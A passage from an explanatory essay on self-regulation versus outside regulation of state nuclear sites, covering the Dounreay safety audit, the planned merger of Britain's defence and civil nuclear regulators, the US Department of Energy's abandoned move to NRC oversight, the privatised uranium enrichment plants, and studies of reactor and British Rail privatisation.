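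A less obvious but more plausible benefit of outside regulation is that it helps to secure money for infrastructure, as funding agencies and laboratory contractors told GAO in the four European countries it visited. That would ease the difficulty of raising money that Konisky and Teodoro include in their model, because a ministry can't easily refuse a laboratory a new ventilation system if an inspector has said that the building must close without one.

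### The Dounreay audit

Dounreay, the Authority's fast-reactor site on the north coast of Scotland, provides better evidence of how licensing worked. Outside inspectors examined the site in detail eight years after the Authority lost its exemption, and they published their findings. But Dounreay was a civil research site with its own problems, so it can't confirm what officials said about AWE.

The inspectorate had already been using its new position, serving two improvement notices on Dounreay in 1995 and two more in October 1996, according to Hansard (1996). It was less successful at informing the public. Its 1997 memorandum on Dounreay's waste warned that the Authority was not giving the danger of an accidental nuclear chain reaction "the respect it deserves", Nuclear Engineering International reported. The memorandum stayed private until 1998 because the Authority considered some of the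 matters in it commercially confidential. The Independent noted that the Authority also chose the day of publication. An operator that can delay criticism keeps some of the protection that self-regulation gave it.

In May 1998, a digger cut a power cable and left Dounreay's Fuel Cycle Area, where staff handled nuclear fuel and waste, without electricity for 16 hours. HSE, which by then ran the inspectorate, and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency ordered an audit of how the whole site managed safety. The audit's terms of reference began with "the effects of contractorisation", meaning the Authority's growing use of outside firms (Hansard, 1998).

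The audit started on 1 June and took three months. The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reported that the auditors found conditions ranging "from the good to the very bad", and suspected that the Authority had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks". They made 143 recommendations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they attributed the problems mainly to organisational changes at the site, which had taken on more contract staff, lost experienced workers and made it less clear who was responsible for safety.

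Having a contractor made AWE easier to license because it gave the inspectorate a company to license. But at Dounreay, the licensee had handed so much work to contractors that it no longer knew enough about its own plants. Licensing depends on an operator that understands the hazard, which neither public nor private ownership guarantees.

The Authority had until 30 November to produce a costed plan, and the two regulators would decide together when the plant could resume work and on what conditions, according to Business Insurance (1998). Hansard shows that the Authority published the plan on the day of the deadline. The Authority accepted that it needed a "culture change", but pointed out that the auditors had also judged Dounreay to be "under proper control under the nuclear licensing regime and presently safe".

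By the second annual review, the regulators had formally closed only nine of the 143 recommendations, although they called progress satisfactory and expected to close about twenty more fairly soon, according to edie's *HSE/SEPA satisfied with progress at Dounreay*. In their final report, they counted 89 as complete. The rest included waste and decommissioning work that would take decades, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Authority strengthened its own staff, partly to prove that it controlled its contractors.

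Critics could fairly say that eight years of licensing had failed to prevent these problems, but many of them may have dated from the years of exemption, and an inspectorate under the Authority's control might never have published them. The audit examined the site only once, so we can't tell from it whether Dounreay was safer in 1998 than in 1989. It does show that the regulators could find serious faults at a state site, make them public and control when work resumed, which is more than an advisory board could have done, although they acted on this scale only after an accident.

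Another state-owned company, Nuclear Restoration Services, now runs Dounreay, and inspectors still visit the site. In June 2026 they followed up a 2024 enforcement letter about major accident hazards and gave the site a green rating, according to ONR (2026).

### Back into state ownership

AWE's contractor model lasted less than three decades. In July 2021 the ministry took AWE plc, the company that runs the sites, back into public ownership and ended the private management contract. ONR still lists AWE plc as the licensee of both sites, under licences dating from March 2000 for Aldermaston and March 2009 for Burghfield.

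When AWE plc succeeded Hunting-BRAE, the site needed a new licence because it had a new operator. In 2021 AWE plc remained the operator and only its shareholder changed, so the existing licences could continue. Courts could still fine the company, as they had done before the ministry took it back.

A government could therefore use a private contractor as a step towards outside regulation and later remove the contractor. The weakness of the British arrangement is its lack of independence, because the Defence Secretary now owns the licensee, buys its product, controls the internal regulator and can exempt the sites from parts of health and safety law. ONR has to check that AWE remains the controlling mind on its sites, which is harder when the owner is also the only customer.

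### Merging the two regulators

The government now plans to abolish the internal regulator, DNSR, by merging it with ONR. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended the merger in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), published that November. Ministers accepted this and the taskforce's 46 other recommendations. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised the first changes by autumn 2026 and a complete merger by the end of 2028, with a "firewall" for national security. In the meantime, ONR leads on projects that involve several regulators and works with DNSR on defence sites.

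The government mainly argues that a merger would be more efficient, because one body could pool scarce experts and operators would not have to deal with two sets of rules. The effect on independence could be more important, because DNSR's inspectors would leave the ministry's chain of command, and submarine reactors and warheads would have an outside safety regulator for the first time.

Moving the inspectors would not be enough. The 1965 Act would still leave out reactors in a means of transport, the 1997 exception would still exempt warhead design, and the navy would still have Crown immunity. Each of these gaps needs its own change in the law. Without those changes, the inspectors would work for a more independent employer but gain few new powers.

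ONR's own independence may also change. The government wants it to take account of economic growth, climate and national security. Under the summary of the government's response, ONR would get a statutory objective "to further the delivery" of those goals, but under the detailed plan it would get only "the ability to consider" them. A regulator that may consider national security can still refuse to let a submarine reactor start. If its job is partly to further the submarine programme, it is closer to the old US Atomic Energy Commission. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) asks how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence.

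Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, researchers associated with the University of Sussex, are more hostile. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reforms play down safety risks and partly serve the military, which they say gets more than £5 billion a year in value from civil nuclear infrastructure. That figure, if right, is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that a merged regulator would be less strict.

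The merger needs legislation, and in May 2026 the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill that would formalise it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September. That month, in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), ONR still described the merger as something the government had "committed to". The Ministry of Defence still regulates the safety of its own submarine reactors and warhead designs.

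## Why does the US Department of Energy still regulate itself?

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy (DOE) promised to put its nuclear sites under outside regulators, much as Britain was doing with its atomic establishments. The change needed an Act of Congress, but DOE never submitted the bill it had promised, and by 1999 it no longer wanted one.

### The promise

GAO reported in May 1998 that DOE and its predecessors paid little attention to the environmental effects of their work until a 1984 lawsuit brought the department under the hazardous waste law. In 1989 DOE sent inspection groups known as Tiger Teams to its sites, where they found significant workplace health and safety problems.

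In 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would seek outside regulation of worker safety by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most American workplaces. In 1994, four members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would have required every new DOE nuclear facility to have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A presidential commission would have considered what to do about the old facilities. DOE asked for time to study the idea. The bill never left committee, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998), which advises on safety at the weapons sites and had opposed the bill.

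O'Leary gave the question to a committee led by John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA. In December 1995 the committee recommended outside regulation of "essentially all aspects of safety" at DOE's nuclear facilities. It cited the contamination of DOE's sites and the immense cost of cleaning them up as clear evidence that "self-regulation has failed". It also found that the department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny. The members couldn't agree on whether the regulator should be NRC or a larger version of the Board. They would have left the safety of nuclear explosives with DOE, as Britain later left warhead design with its Ministry of Defence.

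In December 1996, a group of federal officials, mostly from DOE, turned the recommendation into a ten-year timetable. NRC would take over regulation of the civil research sites in the first five years and the cleanup sites in the next five. The weapons sites would come last, and the Board would then merge into NRC. According to NRC, DOE announced on 20 December that it would submit the legislation. In *Successful Transition of DOE*, the nuclear lawyers Reynolds, Curtiss and Echols wrote that some form of NRC regulation now looked "virtually inevitable".

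### The trial

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first. In November 1997 he and NRC chair Shirley Jackson signed an agreement for a two-year trial of "simulated regulation" at six to ten facilities. NRC staff would inspect each facility, judge it against the standards they thought right for its hazards and report any serious findings to DOE, but could not enforce anything. At the end, the two agencies would advise Congress on whether to give NRC real authority (agreement enclosed in Moler 1998). DOE paid NRC about $227,000 for its early work, and Congress then funded NRC's part directly (NRC 1997).

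GAO pointed to the word "whether" in the agreement. DOE had promised legislation a year earlier, and now it was asking whether it was a good idea. DOE officials replied that the trial was simply a more "business-like" way to proceed.

Three facilities took part before DOE stopped the trial:

| Site | Facility in the trial | Main activity | NRC finished its site work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley, California | The national laboratory | Research with accelerators and radioactive materials | End of 1997 |
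| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Radiochemical Engineering Development Center | Processing of highly radioactive elements | June 1998 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel | Storage of spent fuel from elsewhere | September 1998 |

At Berkeley, the exercise included an inspection, a mock licence application and a mock licence. NRC staff found no significant safety problem and concluded that the laboratory could operate under the kind of broad licence a large university holds. They estimated that regulating it would take a fifth of one employee's time each year, allowing for about two enforcement actions.

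The harder problems at Berkeley were legal. NRC had no authority over particle accelerators, and nobody had settled whether the licence should go to DOE, to the University of California, which ran the laboratory, or to both. There was also a case for making the state of California the regulator. Carl Paperiello, the NRC official who presented the results at a meeting on 19 March 1999, thought that his agency could solve such problems because it had solved similar ones elsewhere (*Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, 1999). NRC issued DOE a licence that day for a facility in Idaho to store debris from the damaged Three Mile Island reactor.

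In July 1999, NRC announced that it had concluded its oversight would require few, if any, changes to the buildings, safety programmes or procedures at the three facilities (NRC 1999). Its new chairman, Dicus, told Congress in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999) that regulating a whole site would be more efficient than regulating one building on it, because the buildings share services such as radiation protection and emergency planning. GAO reported that in one of OSHA's own exercises, inspectors spent six months simulating their work at Argonne National Laboratory in 1996 and found no serious problems.

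These results were encouraging partly because the sites were easy. All three had volunteered, and Berkeley's managers did so because they were confident of passing. None had a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, though these were the original reasons for wanting outside regulation. DOE had about 3,500 nuclear facilities, and its defence and cleanup programmes funded 80% of them. At the March meeting Dicus, then still a commissioner, warned that many other DOE facilities were less safe than she would like, and that NRC regulation of them would be very costly. Jackson replied to critics that the agencies had left out the weapons sites on purpose, since those sites had always come last in the ten-year plan.

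### Richardson's refusal

In August 1998, Acting Secretary Elizabeth Moler still told the Board that outside regulation would bring "clear benefits" if DOE managed the change carefully. She proposed starting with certain civil laboratories and thought that sites close to shutting down might never be suitable. By March 1999, the new Secretary, Bill Richardson, had written to Senator Warner that the trial had not shown the expected benefits and that DOE would hold no more trials.

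Richardson had a reasonable argument. NRC had found that the facilities in the trial were already operating safely, and Jackson herself asked her staff what NRC would add in that case. Paperiello answered that it would add a well-defined process, openness and public confidence, but did not claim that it would reduce accidents.

A finding that few changes are necessary makes outside regulation look both cheap and unnecessary. A trial at a contaminated plutonium plant would probably have shown a higher cost and a larger benefit. The agencies therefore learned least about the sites where the decision mattered most, and the trial could not justify either Richardson's refusal or a full transfer to NRC.

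Richardson's letter also contained an argument against his decision. He promised that DOE would "redouble its efforts" on safety, and he admitted that it needed to get better at overseeing compliance and holding managers to account, which are a regulator's main tasks. Edward McGaffigan, another NRC commissioner, read the passages aloud at the March meeting and said that the new safety measures Richardson listed sounded more costly than NRC regulation.

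The two agencies never agreed on a joint account of the trial. McGaffigan said that the Berkeley report had been ready for most of a year but that DOE would not agree to its release. Paperiello said that DOE's attitude had changed with its management, and that this had affected its revisions to the reports. DOE eventually gave Congress its own versions, and NRC submitted a separate report. Dicus testified that NRC's conclusions differed "considerably" from DOE's. GAO told Congress in July 1999 that Richardson's position conflicted with DOE's own trial results, and that each of the last three Secretaries had changed the department's policy.

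### What would outside regulation have cost?

Richardson and his officials objected mainly to the cost. An assistant secretary had testified that DOE would have to spend $80 million at Berkeley alone, mostly to dismantle and decontaminate old equipment. The main item in dispute was the Bevatron, a disused accelerator. Paperiello answered that NRC had no plan to speed up the work and could not have ordered it, since it had no authority over accelerators. If DOE had to dismantle the Bevatron eventually, outside regulation could at most have made it pay for the work sooner.

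Estimates for the whole complex were far higher. NRC had calculated in 1995 that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year. DOE staff estimated the department's own costs at $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion in total, depending on how flexibly NRC applied its rules. They warned that the total could be even higher, citing the uranium enrichment plants, which had already moved to NRC regulation. Dicus considered DOE's estimates of the transition costs "considerably higher than is justified".

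In October 2001 the congressional committees that control DOE's budget narrowed the question to ten science laboratories. They told the department to write a plan for moving these to NRC and OSHA. The two regulators supplied estimates, which GAO published in June 2002:

| | NRC | OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost once established | $4.5m | $2.13m |
| Staff once established | 22.1 | 19 |
| Transition | $6.8m in 2003 and $6.4m in 2004 | $445,000 to set up an office, plus $6.35m over five years for new radiation standards |

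The two regulators would together have cost $6.63 million a year after the transition. Adding accelerators would have raised NRC's share by $0.3 million and the total to about $6.9 million, the figure in DOE's plan a month later. That is about 0.15% of what the government was spending to run the laboratories, and less than the $8.6 million DOE spent in 2002 on its own staff to oversee safety there.

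NRC's estimate assumed that the laboratories were generally safe, that the contractors would hold the licences and that NRC would suspend its decommissioning rules. The cost also varied greatly with the hazard. Six of the laboratories would each have needed a fifth of one employee's time, while Oak Ridge would have needed five employees, three licences and a resident inspector. The low total for ten science laboratories is therefore a poor guide to what regulating the weapons plants would require.

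In 2002 DOE described its position on external regulation as "neutral". It said that the Secretary lacked the information to decide and that it needed another study, lasting six to nine months. GAO accepted that nobody could work out the full cost until DOE had compared its buildings with the regulators' standards, decided who would hold the licences and settled what its own safety staff would do under external regulation. But DOE was responsible for these steps, and it had been studying the subject for most of a decade. When the plan arrived, a month late, a congressional committee called it "grossly inadequate".

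### Paying for two layers

The cost of external regulation depended mostly on whether DOE would reduce its own oversight once NRC and OSHA began regulating the laboratories. In 2002 DOE and its contractors spent $145 million on safety at the ten laboratories, and about 95% of the safety staff were contractors' employees. GAO found in May 2003 that DOE's demands for reports and information largely determined how many safety staff the contractors employed. If DOE kept all its demands, the contractors would have to answer to three bodies instead of one, and DOE would need extra staff to deal with NRC and OSHA.

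GAO asked managers at DOE and the laboratories how their staffing would change under different arrangements. It then estimated for itself what would happen if DOE copied NASA, which supervises the contractor at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory lightly and relies on outside regulators. The right-hand column below adds the regulators' $6.9 million a year to GAO's figures and leaves out transition costs.

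| DOE's role after the change | DOE and contractor safety costs per year | Total including the regulators |
|---|---|---|
| DOE holds the licences and supervises as before | $4.0m to $5.2m more | $10.9m to $12.1m more |
| Contractors hold the licences, DOE supervises as before | $0.6m to $0.9m less | $6.0m to $6.3m more |
| Contractors hold the licences, DOE follows normal industry practice | $7.6m to $9.5m less | $0.7m to $2.6m less |
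| DOE copies NASA | $41.2m less | $34.3m less |

McGaffigan predicted in 1999 that adding NRC inspection to DOE supervision would be "the worst of all worlds", and these figures support his prediction. The contractors agreed, and directors of six of the ten laboratories told GAO they wanted outside regulation, provided they held the licences and DOE substantially reduced its own oversight.

The $41 million saving is the weakest number in the table. It rests on a finding that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had 28% fewer safety staff for its size than Berkeley. For a fair comparison, DOE had left out jobs such as radiation safety and fire protection, which cut Berkeley's count from 150 people to 41. GAO then seems to have applied the 28% reduction to nearly all the contractors' safety staff, including those in the kinds of jobs DOE had left out. If the comparable jobs made up the same share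 of safety spending everywhere as at Berkeley, the contractors would save roughly $10 million a year, not $35 million. Outside regulation would still have saved more than it cost, but by much less.

DOE raised a different objection, that it could stop asking for unnecessary information without an outside regulator. That is true, but a department solely responsible for safety has good reason to keep asking, and regulation by NRC would have given it a reason to stop. GAO concluded that the main obstacle was "philosophical opposition rather than data limitations".

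Congress was also divided over external regulation. In 2003 the budget committees told NRC and OSHA to audit the ten laboratories and estimate the cost of meeting outside standards. The defence legislation for the same year told DOE to write its own worker safety rule, flexible enough to suit each workplace. DOE could therefore claim that Congress had endorsed self-regulation, even though part of Congress was trying to end it.

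### The Board and national security

Congress had considered the weapons sites separately in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board instead of a regulator. The Board can investigate, issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and review the design of a new plant before construction starts. It makes recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who may reject them. If it finds a severe or imminent danger, it also writes to the president. But it can't license a plant, fine anyone or stop work.

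By November 1998 the Board had made 174 recommendations, and no Secretary had rejected any of them. It had persuaded DOE to bring its safety standards closer to NRC's and to set up its first department-wide system of technical qualifications. This record is impressive but hard to interpret, because a board that knows the Secretary can refuse may avoid asking for anything too expensive, and a Secretary can accept a recommendation without carrying it out quickly.

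That month the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advised Congress against outside regulation of the weapons sites, mainly because of delay. NRC licensing can involve formal hearings, in which opponents may take part, followed by reviews and court appeals. The company Louisiana Energy Services had spent several years in hearings over an enrichment plant without getting a licence. The Board feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use the same procedure to cripple the weapons programme. It argued that even a short disruption could make other countries doubt that American weapons worked, which would weaken deterrence.

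The Board also objected that NRC has no stake in the success of the work it regulates. By refusing a licence, NRC could in effect overrule the president and Congress on a matter of national security.

The Board's objection about delay is largely to American licensing procedure, because it assumed NRC would treat a warhead plant much like a commercial reactor. Congress could have written a faster procedure with closed hearings. Britain had licensed its two warhead sites the year before. Officials at comparable foreign laboratories, including defence laboratories, told GAO they did not see outside regulation as a threat to national security.

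The objection that a regulator could overrule the president is harder to answer, because a regulator is of little use if it can't refuse work that the government wants. Congress could have let the president override a refusal by written order. The work could then have gone ahead, and everyone would have known who had accepted the risk.

The Board had an interest in the outcome because the ten-year plan would have abolished it as a separate body. NRC also had an interest because it stood to gain a large new area of work, although Dicus told Congress that NRC did not seek the job and could not do it without more money and staff.

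DOE later extended the security argument to the science laboratories. In its 2003 reply to GAO, it said that the Pacific Northwest laboratory alone had done $164.6 million of work for the nuclear weapons agency in the previous year, including research on "dirty bombs". An outside regulator could hold up such work without having to consider its importance. Such work blurs the line between civil and military laboratories, but it would be a stronger reason to exempt particular projects than to exempt ten whole laboratories. The Board covers only defence nuclear facilities, so civil work at these laboratories doesn't even get its advice.

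### Fining the contractors

DOE can also fine the companies and universities that run its sites, which avoids having the state pay itself. Congress gave it this power in 1988 by amending the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government covers its nuclear contractors' liability for accidents. DOE needed this power because some of the nuclear material at its sites had deteriorated or lacked proper packaging, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1999).

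However, Congress exempted certain non-profit contractors from paying fines, including the University of California, which ran the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), Congress removed the exemption only in 2005. Until then, some of the organisations that handled the country's most dangerous materials could break DOE's nuclear safety rules without having to pay a fine.

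The enforcement staff also answer to the Energy Secretary, who is responsible for getting the work done. They rely heavily on contractors to report their own violations and generally investigate only the more serious ones. Of the 25 most frequently recorded violations, nine were at least as common in 2007 as in 2005. The other 16 had become less common, so enforcement may have had some effect, but GAO noted that repeated violations were supposed to be a priority.

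### The department's own safety office

DOE had no outside regulator, so it depended on an internal one. In 2006 it created the Office of Health, Safety and Security, its only safety office independent of the programme offices, which run the research, cleanup and weapons work. GAO examined the office in 2008 and found that it fell short on independence, expertise, inspection, enforcement and public access.

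The most serious weakness concerned the "safety basis", DOE's version of a safety case, which analyses a facility's hazards and controls. The programme office that wanted a facility to run also approved its safety basis, and the independent office had no part in the decision. Thirty-one of DOE's 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities lacked a safety basis that met rules dating from 2001. Nobody had updated the old documents for 21 of these, and the documents for the other ten were unfinished. The independent office did not know how many facilities lacked a compliant safety basis until GAO carried out its own survey.

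The office had also not inspected eight of the 22 high-hazard sites in the previous five years. It had no staff at any site, because DOE had withdrawn the predecessor office's representatives in 1999, the year Richardson promised to redouble the department's efforts. DOE considered these representatives redundant because the programme offices had their own people at the sites.

DOE called GAO's report "fundamentally flawed" and complained that GAO had judged the office by GAO's own view of what such an office should do. This criticism has some merit, because an out-of-date safety document does not mean an accident has occurred, and GAO did not try to assess safety across the whole department. But an internal regulator that doesn't know which facilities have up-to-date safety documents can't give much assurance about the safety of those facilities. In 2007, GAO had also reported recurring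 accidents and safety violations at three weapons laboratories.

DOE accepted most of GAO's recommendations but rejected two as expensive and redundant. These would have given DOE's internal safety office a say over the safety basis of new facilities and a presence at the sites. DOE had objected to regulation by NRC and OSHA partly because it would duplicate DOE's own oversight, and it now objected to a stronger internal office because that would duplicate the work of the programme offices. Applied consistently, this reasoning would leave safety to the programme offices, which are also responsible for getting the work done.

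By then DOE was under less pressure to change. The Board told GAO that the existing arrangements were satisfactory at the sites it covered. NRC's commissioners, who in 1997 had endorsed taking over regulation of DOE's nuclear facilities, had expressed no view on expanding their role. DOE has since gained authority, with a new role in approving private reactors.

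## What has privatisation done to safety?

When a government sells a hazardous business, it often introduces a new safety regulator at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the sale's effect on safety. If safety improves, the cause may be the profit motive, as supporters of the sale claim, or inspectors with the power to impose fines, who might have achieved the same under the old owner. A weak regulator may also be at fault for a decline that opponents blame on the new owner.

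The US government changed the regulator of its uranium enrichment business almost 17 months before it changed the owner, so researchers can look at each change separately.

### The enrichment corporation

The business had two plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio, which began enriching uranium in the 1950s. They repeatedly pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through barriers with tiny pores until the gas contained enough of the fissile isotope uranium-235 to make reactor fuel. In October 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government corporation, to run the plants at a profit and to plan its own sale. DOE kept ownership of the plants and leased them to USEC from 1 July 1993. The later dates come from NRC's *Report to Congress on the Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, which covers 1998 to 2003, and from NRC's *Final Report to Congress on the Health,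 Safety, and Environmental Conditions*.

| Period | Operator | Operator's owner | Main safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until July 1993 | DOE and its predecessors | US government | DOE and its predecessors |
| July 1993 to March 1997 | USEC | US government | DOE |
| March 1997 to July 1998 | USEC | US government | NRC |
| From 28 July 1998 | USEC | Private shareholders | NRC |
| From October 2011 (Portsmouth) and February 2015 (Paducah) | DOE | US government | DOE |

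NRC regulated only the areas that USEC leased. DOE remained responsible for the old waste and, until October 2000, for the highly enriched uranium at Portsmouth. GAO noted that OSHA also regulated the leased plants.

### A certificate instead of a licence

Congress required USEC to get a certificate of compliance "in lieu of" an ordinary licence (*42 USC 2297f*). NRC set out its draft rules in *Certification of Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (1994). It adapted most of them from the rules for private plants that handle enriched uranium, so the safety standards were much the same as a licensee's, though the procedure was easier.

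The main concession was that USEC could run a plant that did not meet NRC's rules. DOE had to write a compliance plan that listed each fault, justified operating with it and set a deadline for fixing it. NRC had to approve the plan. Without this arrangement, NRC might have had to shut down two plants that the Atomic Energy Commission had built to different standards decades earlier.

Certification also involved no formal hearing, but members of the public could comment in writing, attend a meeting and ask the commissioners to review a decision. NRC first proposed to renew the certificates every year, but the law later required renewal only every five years. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned Congress in November 1998 that licensing could tie up the weapons sites in years of hearings, NRC had already been regulating the enrichment plants for 20 months under a procedure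 that did not require hearings.

The Privatization Act of April 1996 let NRC fine USEC, but it also gave NRC a duty that fits poorly with safety regulation. According to an NRC staff paper (1997), NRC had to refuse a certificate if it judged that issuing one would endanger a "reliable and economical" domestic supply of enrichment. The provision was aimed mainly at foreign control, but it made a safety regulator consider the security of the fuel supply, somewhat as the old Atomic Energy Commission had done.

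### What the outside regulator achieved

NRC staff rejected USEC's first applications in May 1995. *Status of Certification of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation's Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (Taylor, 1996), dated March 1996, describes what they found while reviewing the revised versions. The plants had 35 autoclaves, steel vessels in which workers heat cylinders holding 10 to 14 tons of solid uranium hexafluoride until it turns to gas. If a cylinder leaks, the autoclave has to contain the gas. Since the autoclaves were installed, nobody had tested them at the pressure of a real accident. USEC had also proposed inadequate quality checks for some of the systems that confine the gas, prevent accidental chain reactions and fight fires.

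NRC issued the certificates on 26 November 1996 and took over on 3 March 1997. The two compliance plans contained 99 items, 53 at Paducah and 46 at Portsmouth. Fifty-five of the items concerned programmes such as training and maintenance, 26 concerned equipment and 18 were minor. USEC fitted autoclaves with better valves and alarms and installed horns and lights to warn people in neighbouring buildings of an accidental chain reaction. At Paducah it reinforced two main process buildings against earthquakes and braced the pumps and pipes inside them.

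DOE deserves some of the credit, because it discovered the earthquake problem itself in 1995, while updating the plants' safety analyses, and restricted operations at Paducah until USEC could strengthen the buildings. DOE had begun the update in 1985 and finished it in February 1997, just before NRC took over. The approaching handover may have made DOE finish, although it had scheduled the work before NRC issued any certificate.

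NRC then found that DOE's analysis had underestimated another earthquake hazard. Some vessels holding uranium hexafluoride at Paducah could fail in an earthquake and release more of it beyond the site than previously assumed. In April 1998 NRC ordered USEC, which the government still owned, to keep the vessels' contents to a minimum until it had strengthened the vessels (Travers 1998, *Report to Congress on the Gaseous Diffusion Plants*).

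The part of the Paducah site that DOE still regulated offers a rough comparison. EHS Today's *Paducah Workers Not at Risk, DOE Concludes* reports a DOE team's finding that the department had not analysed or resolved chain-reaction hazards in its storage areas more than two years after they were identified. DOE then sent two full-time representatives to the site, where NRC had stationed two resident inspectors from the start. The comparison is unfair to DOE in one respect, because it had kept the areas with the oldest and least documented material.

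It is harder to show that the upgrades prevented any harm. NRC accepted in 1994 that the plants had operated safely for about 40 years. Radiation doses were already low, with the highest dose to any worker at 365 millirem in 1997 and 359 in 1999, against a legal limit of 5,000. The upgrades mainly protected against rare events such as a strong earthquake, and none occurred.

### What the sale changed

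On 28 May 1998 NRC consented to the transfer of the certificates to a private company, and two months later the US Treasury sold USEC on the stock market. The plants, lease and regulator stayed the same. NRC's inspection records for the two plants look at first like good evidence for privatisation:

| Year to 30 September | Violations | Inspection hours | Violations per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
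| 1998 (state-owned for ten months) | 102 | About 9,700 | 10.5 |
| 1999 | 55 | 10,353 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 27 | 8,202 | 3.3 |
| 2001 | 35 | 6,224 | 5.6 |
| 2002 | 28 | 6,657 | 4.2 |
| 2003 | 23 | 5,777 | 4.0 |

Violations nearly halved in the first full year of private ownership, although inspectors spent slightly more time at the plants. However, by its own count, USEC had completed 89 of the 99 items in the compliance plans by the end of September 1998, and the government had owned the company for nearly all of that time. New procedures and training would probably have reduced violations soon afterwards under any owner. The later fall is also partly due to Portsmouth having less to inspect after it stopped enriching uranium in May 2001.

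The sale did not solve the problems that worried NRC most about USEC's management. In 1998 NRC suspected that staff were afraid to report safety concerns, and a contractor's survey found "pockets" of employees who expected retaliation. After the sale, NRC fined the company $88,000 for demoting a Paducah supervisor after he raised nuclear safety concerns. NRC fined it another $55,000 after a substantial fire at Portsmouth in December 1998, which the company had failed to declare as an alert. NRC had already imposed three $55,000 fines in the year of the sale.

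On this evidence, the outside regulator clearly improved the plants, while the sale made little visible difference to safety. AWE is a partial parallel, because Britain changed its operator and regulator but the state kept ownership of the sites.

### Reactors that changed hands

American power reactors provide a cleaner test of how ownership affects safety, because the NRC licensed them both before and after they changed owners. After states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold electricity in wholesale markets.

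Some policymakers feared that companies seeking profit would neglect safety. Others expected safer plants, because firms that owned several reactors could manage them better and would try hard to avoid costly shutdowns (Hausman 2011, a working paper also called *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*).

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups of reactors on several measures of safety, using a method called difference-in-differences. The method subtracts the change at the reactors that utilities kept from the change at those they sold:

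effect = (*S*after − *S*before) − (*K*after − *K*before)

Here *S* is the average number of incidents a year at the sold reactors and *K* the average at those the utilities kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that *S* fell from 3.0 to 1.8 and *K* from 3.0 to 2.2. Incidents at the sold reactors fell by 1.2 a year, but 0.8 of that drop would probably have happened without the sale, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.4 fewer incidents a year. Looking only at the sold reactors before and after the sale would have overstated the benefit threefold.

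Hausman concluded that safety improved after the sales and the removal of price regulation, even though the plants also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), written for a wider audience, she made a more cautious claim, which is safer to rely on, that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

The likely explanation is that an independent producer loses revenue for every hour an incident stops its reactor, while a utility with regulated prices may be able to recover much of its cost from customers. But this incentive is strongest for preventing faults that often stop a plant, and weaker for precautions against an accident that may never happen, especially since US law limits how much a reactor owner would have to pay after a catastrophe. Like the pollution records, data on reactor incidents are weak evidence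 about catastrophes.

The method also assumes that, without the sales, safety at the two groups of reactors would have changed at the same pace. That could be wrong if utilities sold the reactors that were about to improve, or if buyers chose them for that reason.

Most of these reactors also went from one kind of private owner to another, rather than from the state to a private owner, because private shareholders usually own American "public utilities". The study therefore shows that a stronger profit motive need not damage safety under an established regulator, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a ministry sells a plant. Hausman's result also can't be attributed to the profit motive alone, because price regulation ended at the same time and some buyers ran several reactors. Sorensen Montoya's study of water systems had the opposite complication, because the change of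 owner also brought in a price regulator.

### British Rail after the sale

Britain's railway is a better example of a state body that became private, although it was reorganised at the same time. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail, which had run the whole main-line network, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Critics feared that the break-up and inexperienced new operators would make the railway more dangerous.

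In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) compared the privatised railway with British Rail's past because no second British railway had stayed in state hands. Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, analysed almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. The average number of accidents per train-kilometre had fallen for every main type over the 27 years to 1993. He extended those trends past 1993 and compared the projection with what happened.

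If the accident rate falls by the same proportion every year, the projection for year *t* is

*A* = *K* × *r* × (1 − *d*)^(*t* − 1993)

where *K* is the distance that trains travel in that year, *r* is the accident rate in 1993 and *d* is the yearly fall. Multiplying by distance matters because a busier railway would have more accidents even if each journey were equally safe.

Evans found that most types of rail accident fell faster after privatisation than before. He estimated that about 150 people had probably survived who would have died if the old trends had continued, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, made the stronger claim in *Privatisation Improved the Railways* that safety improved faster for all classes of accident.

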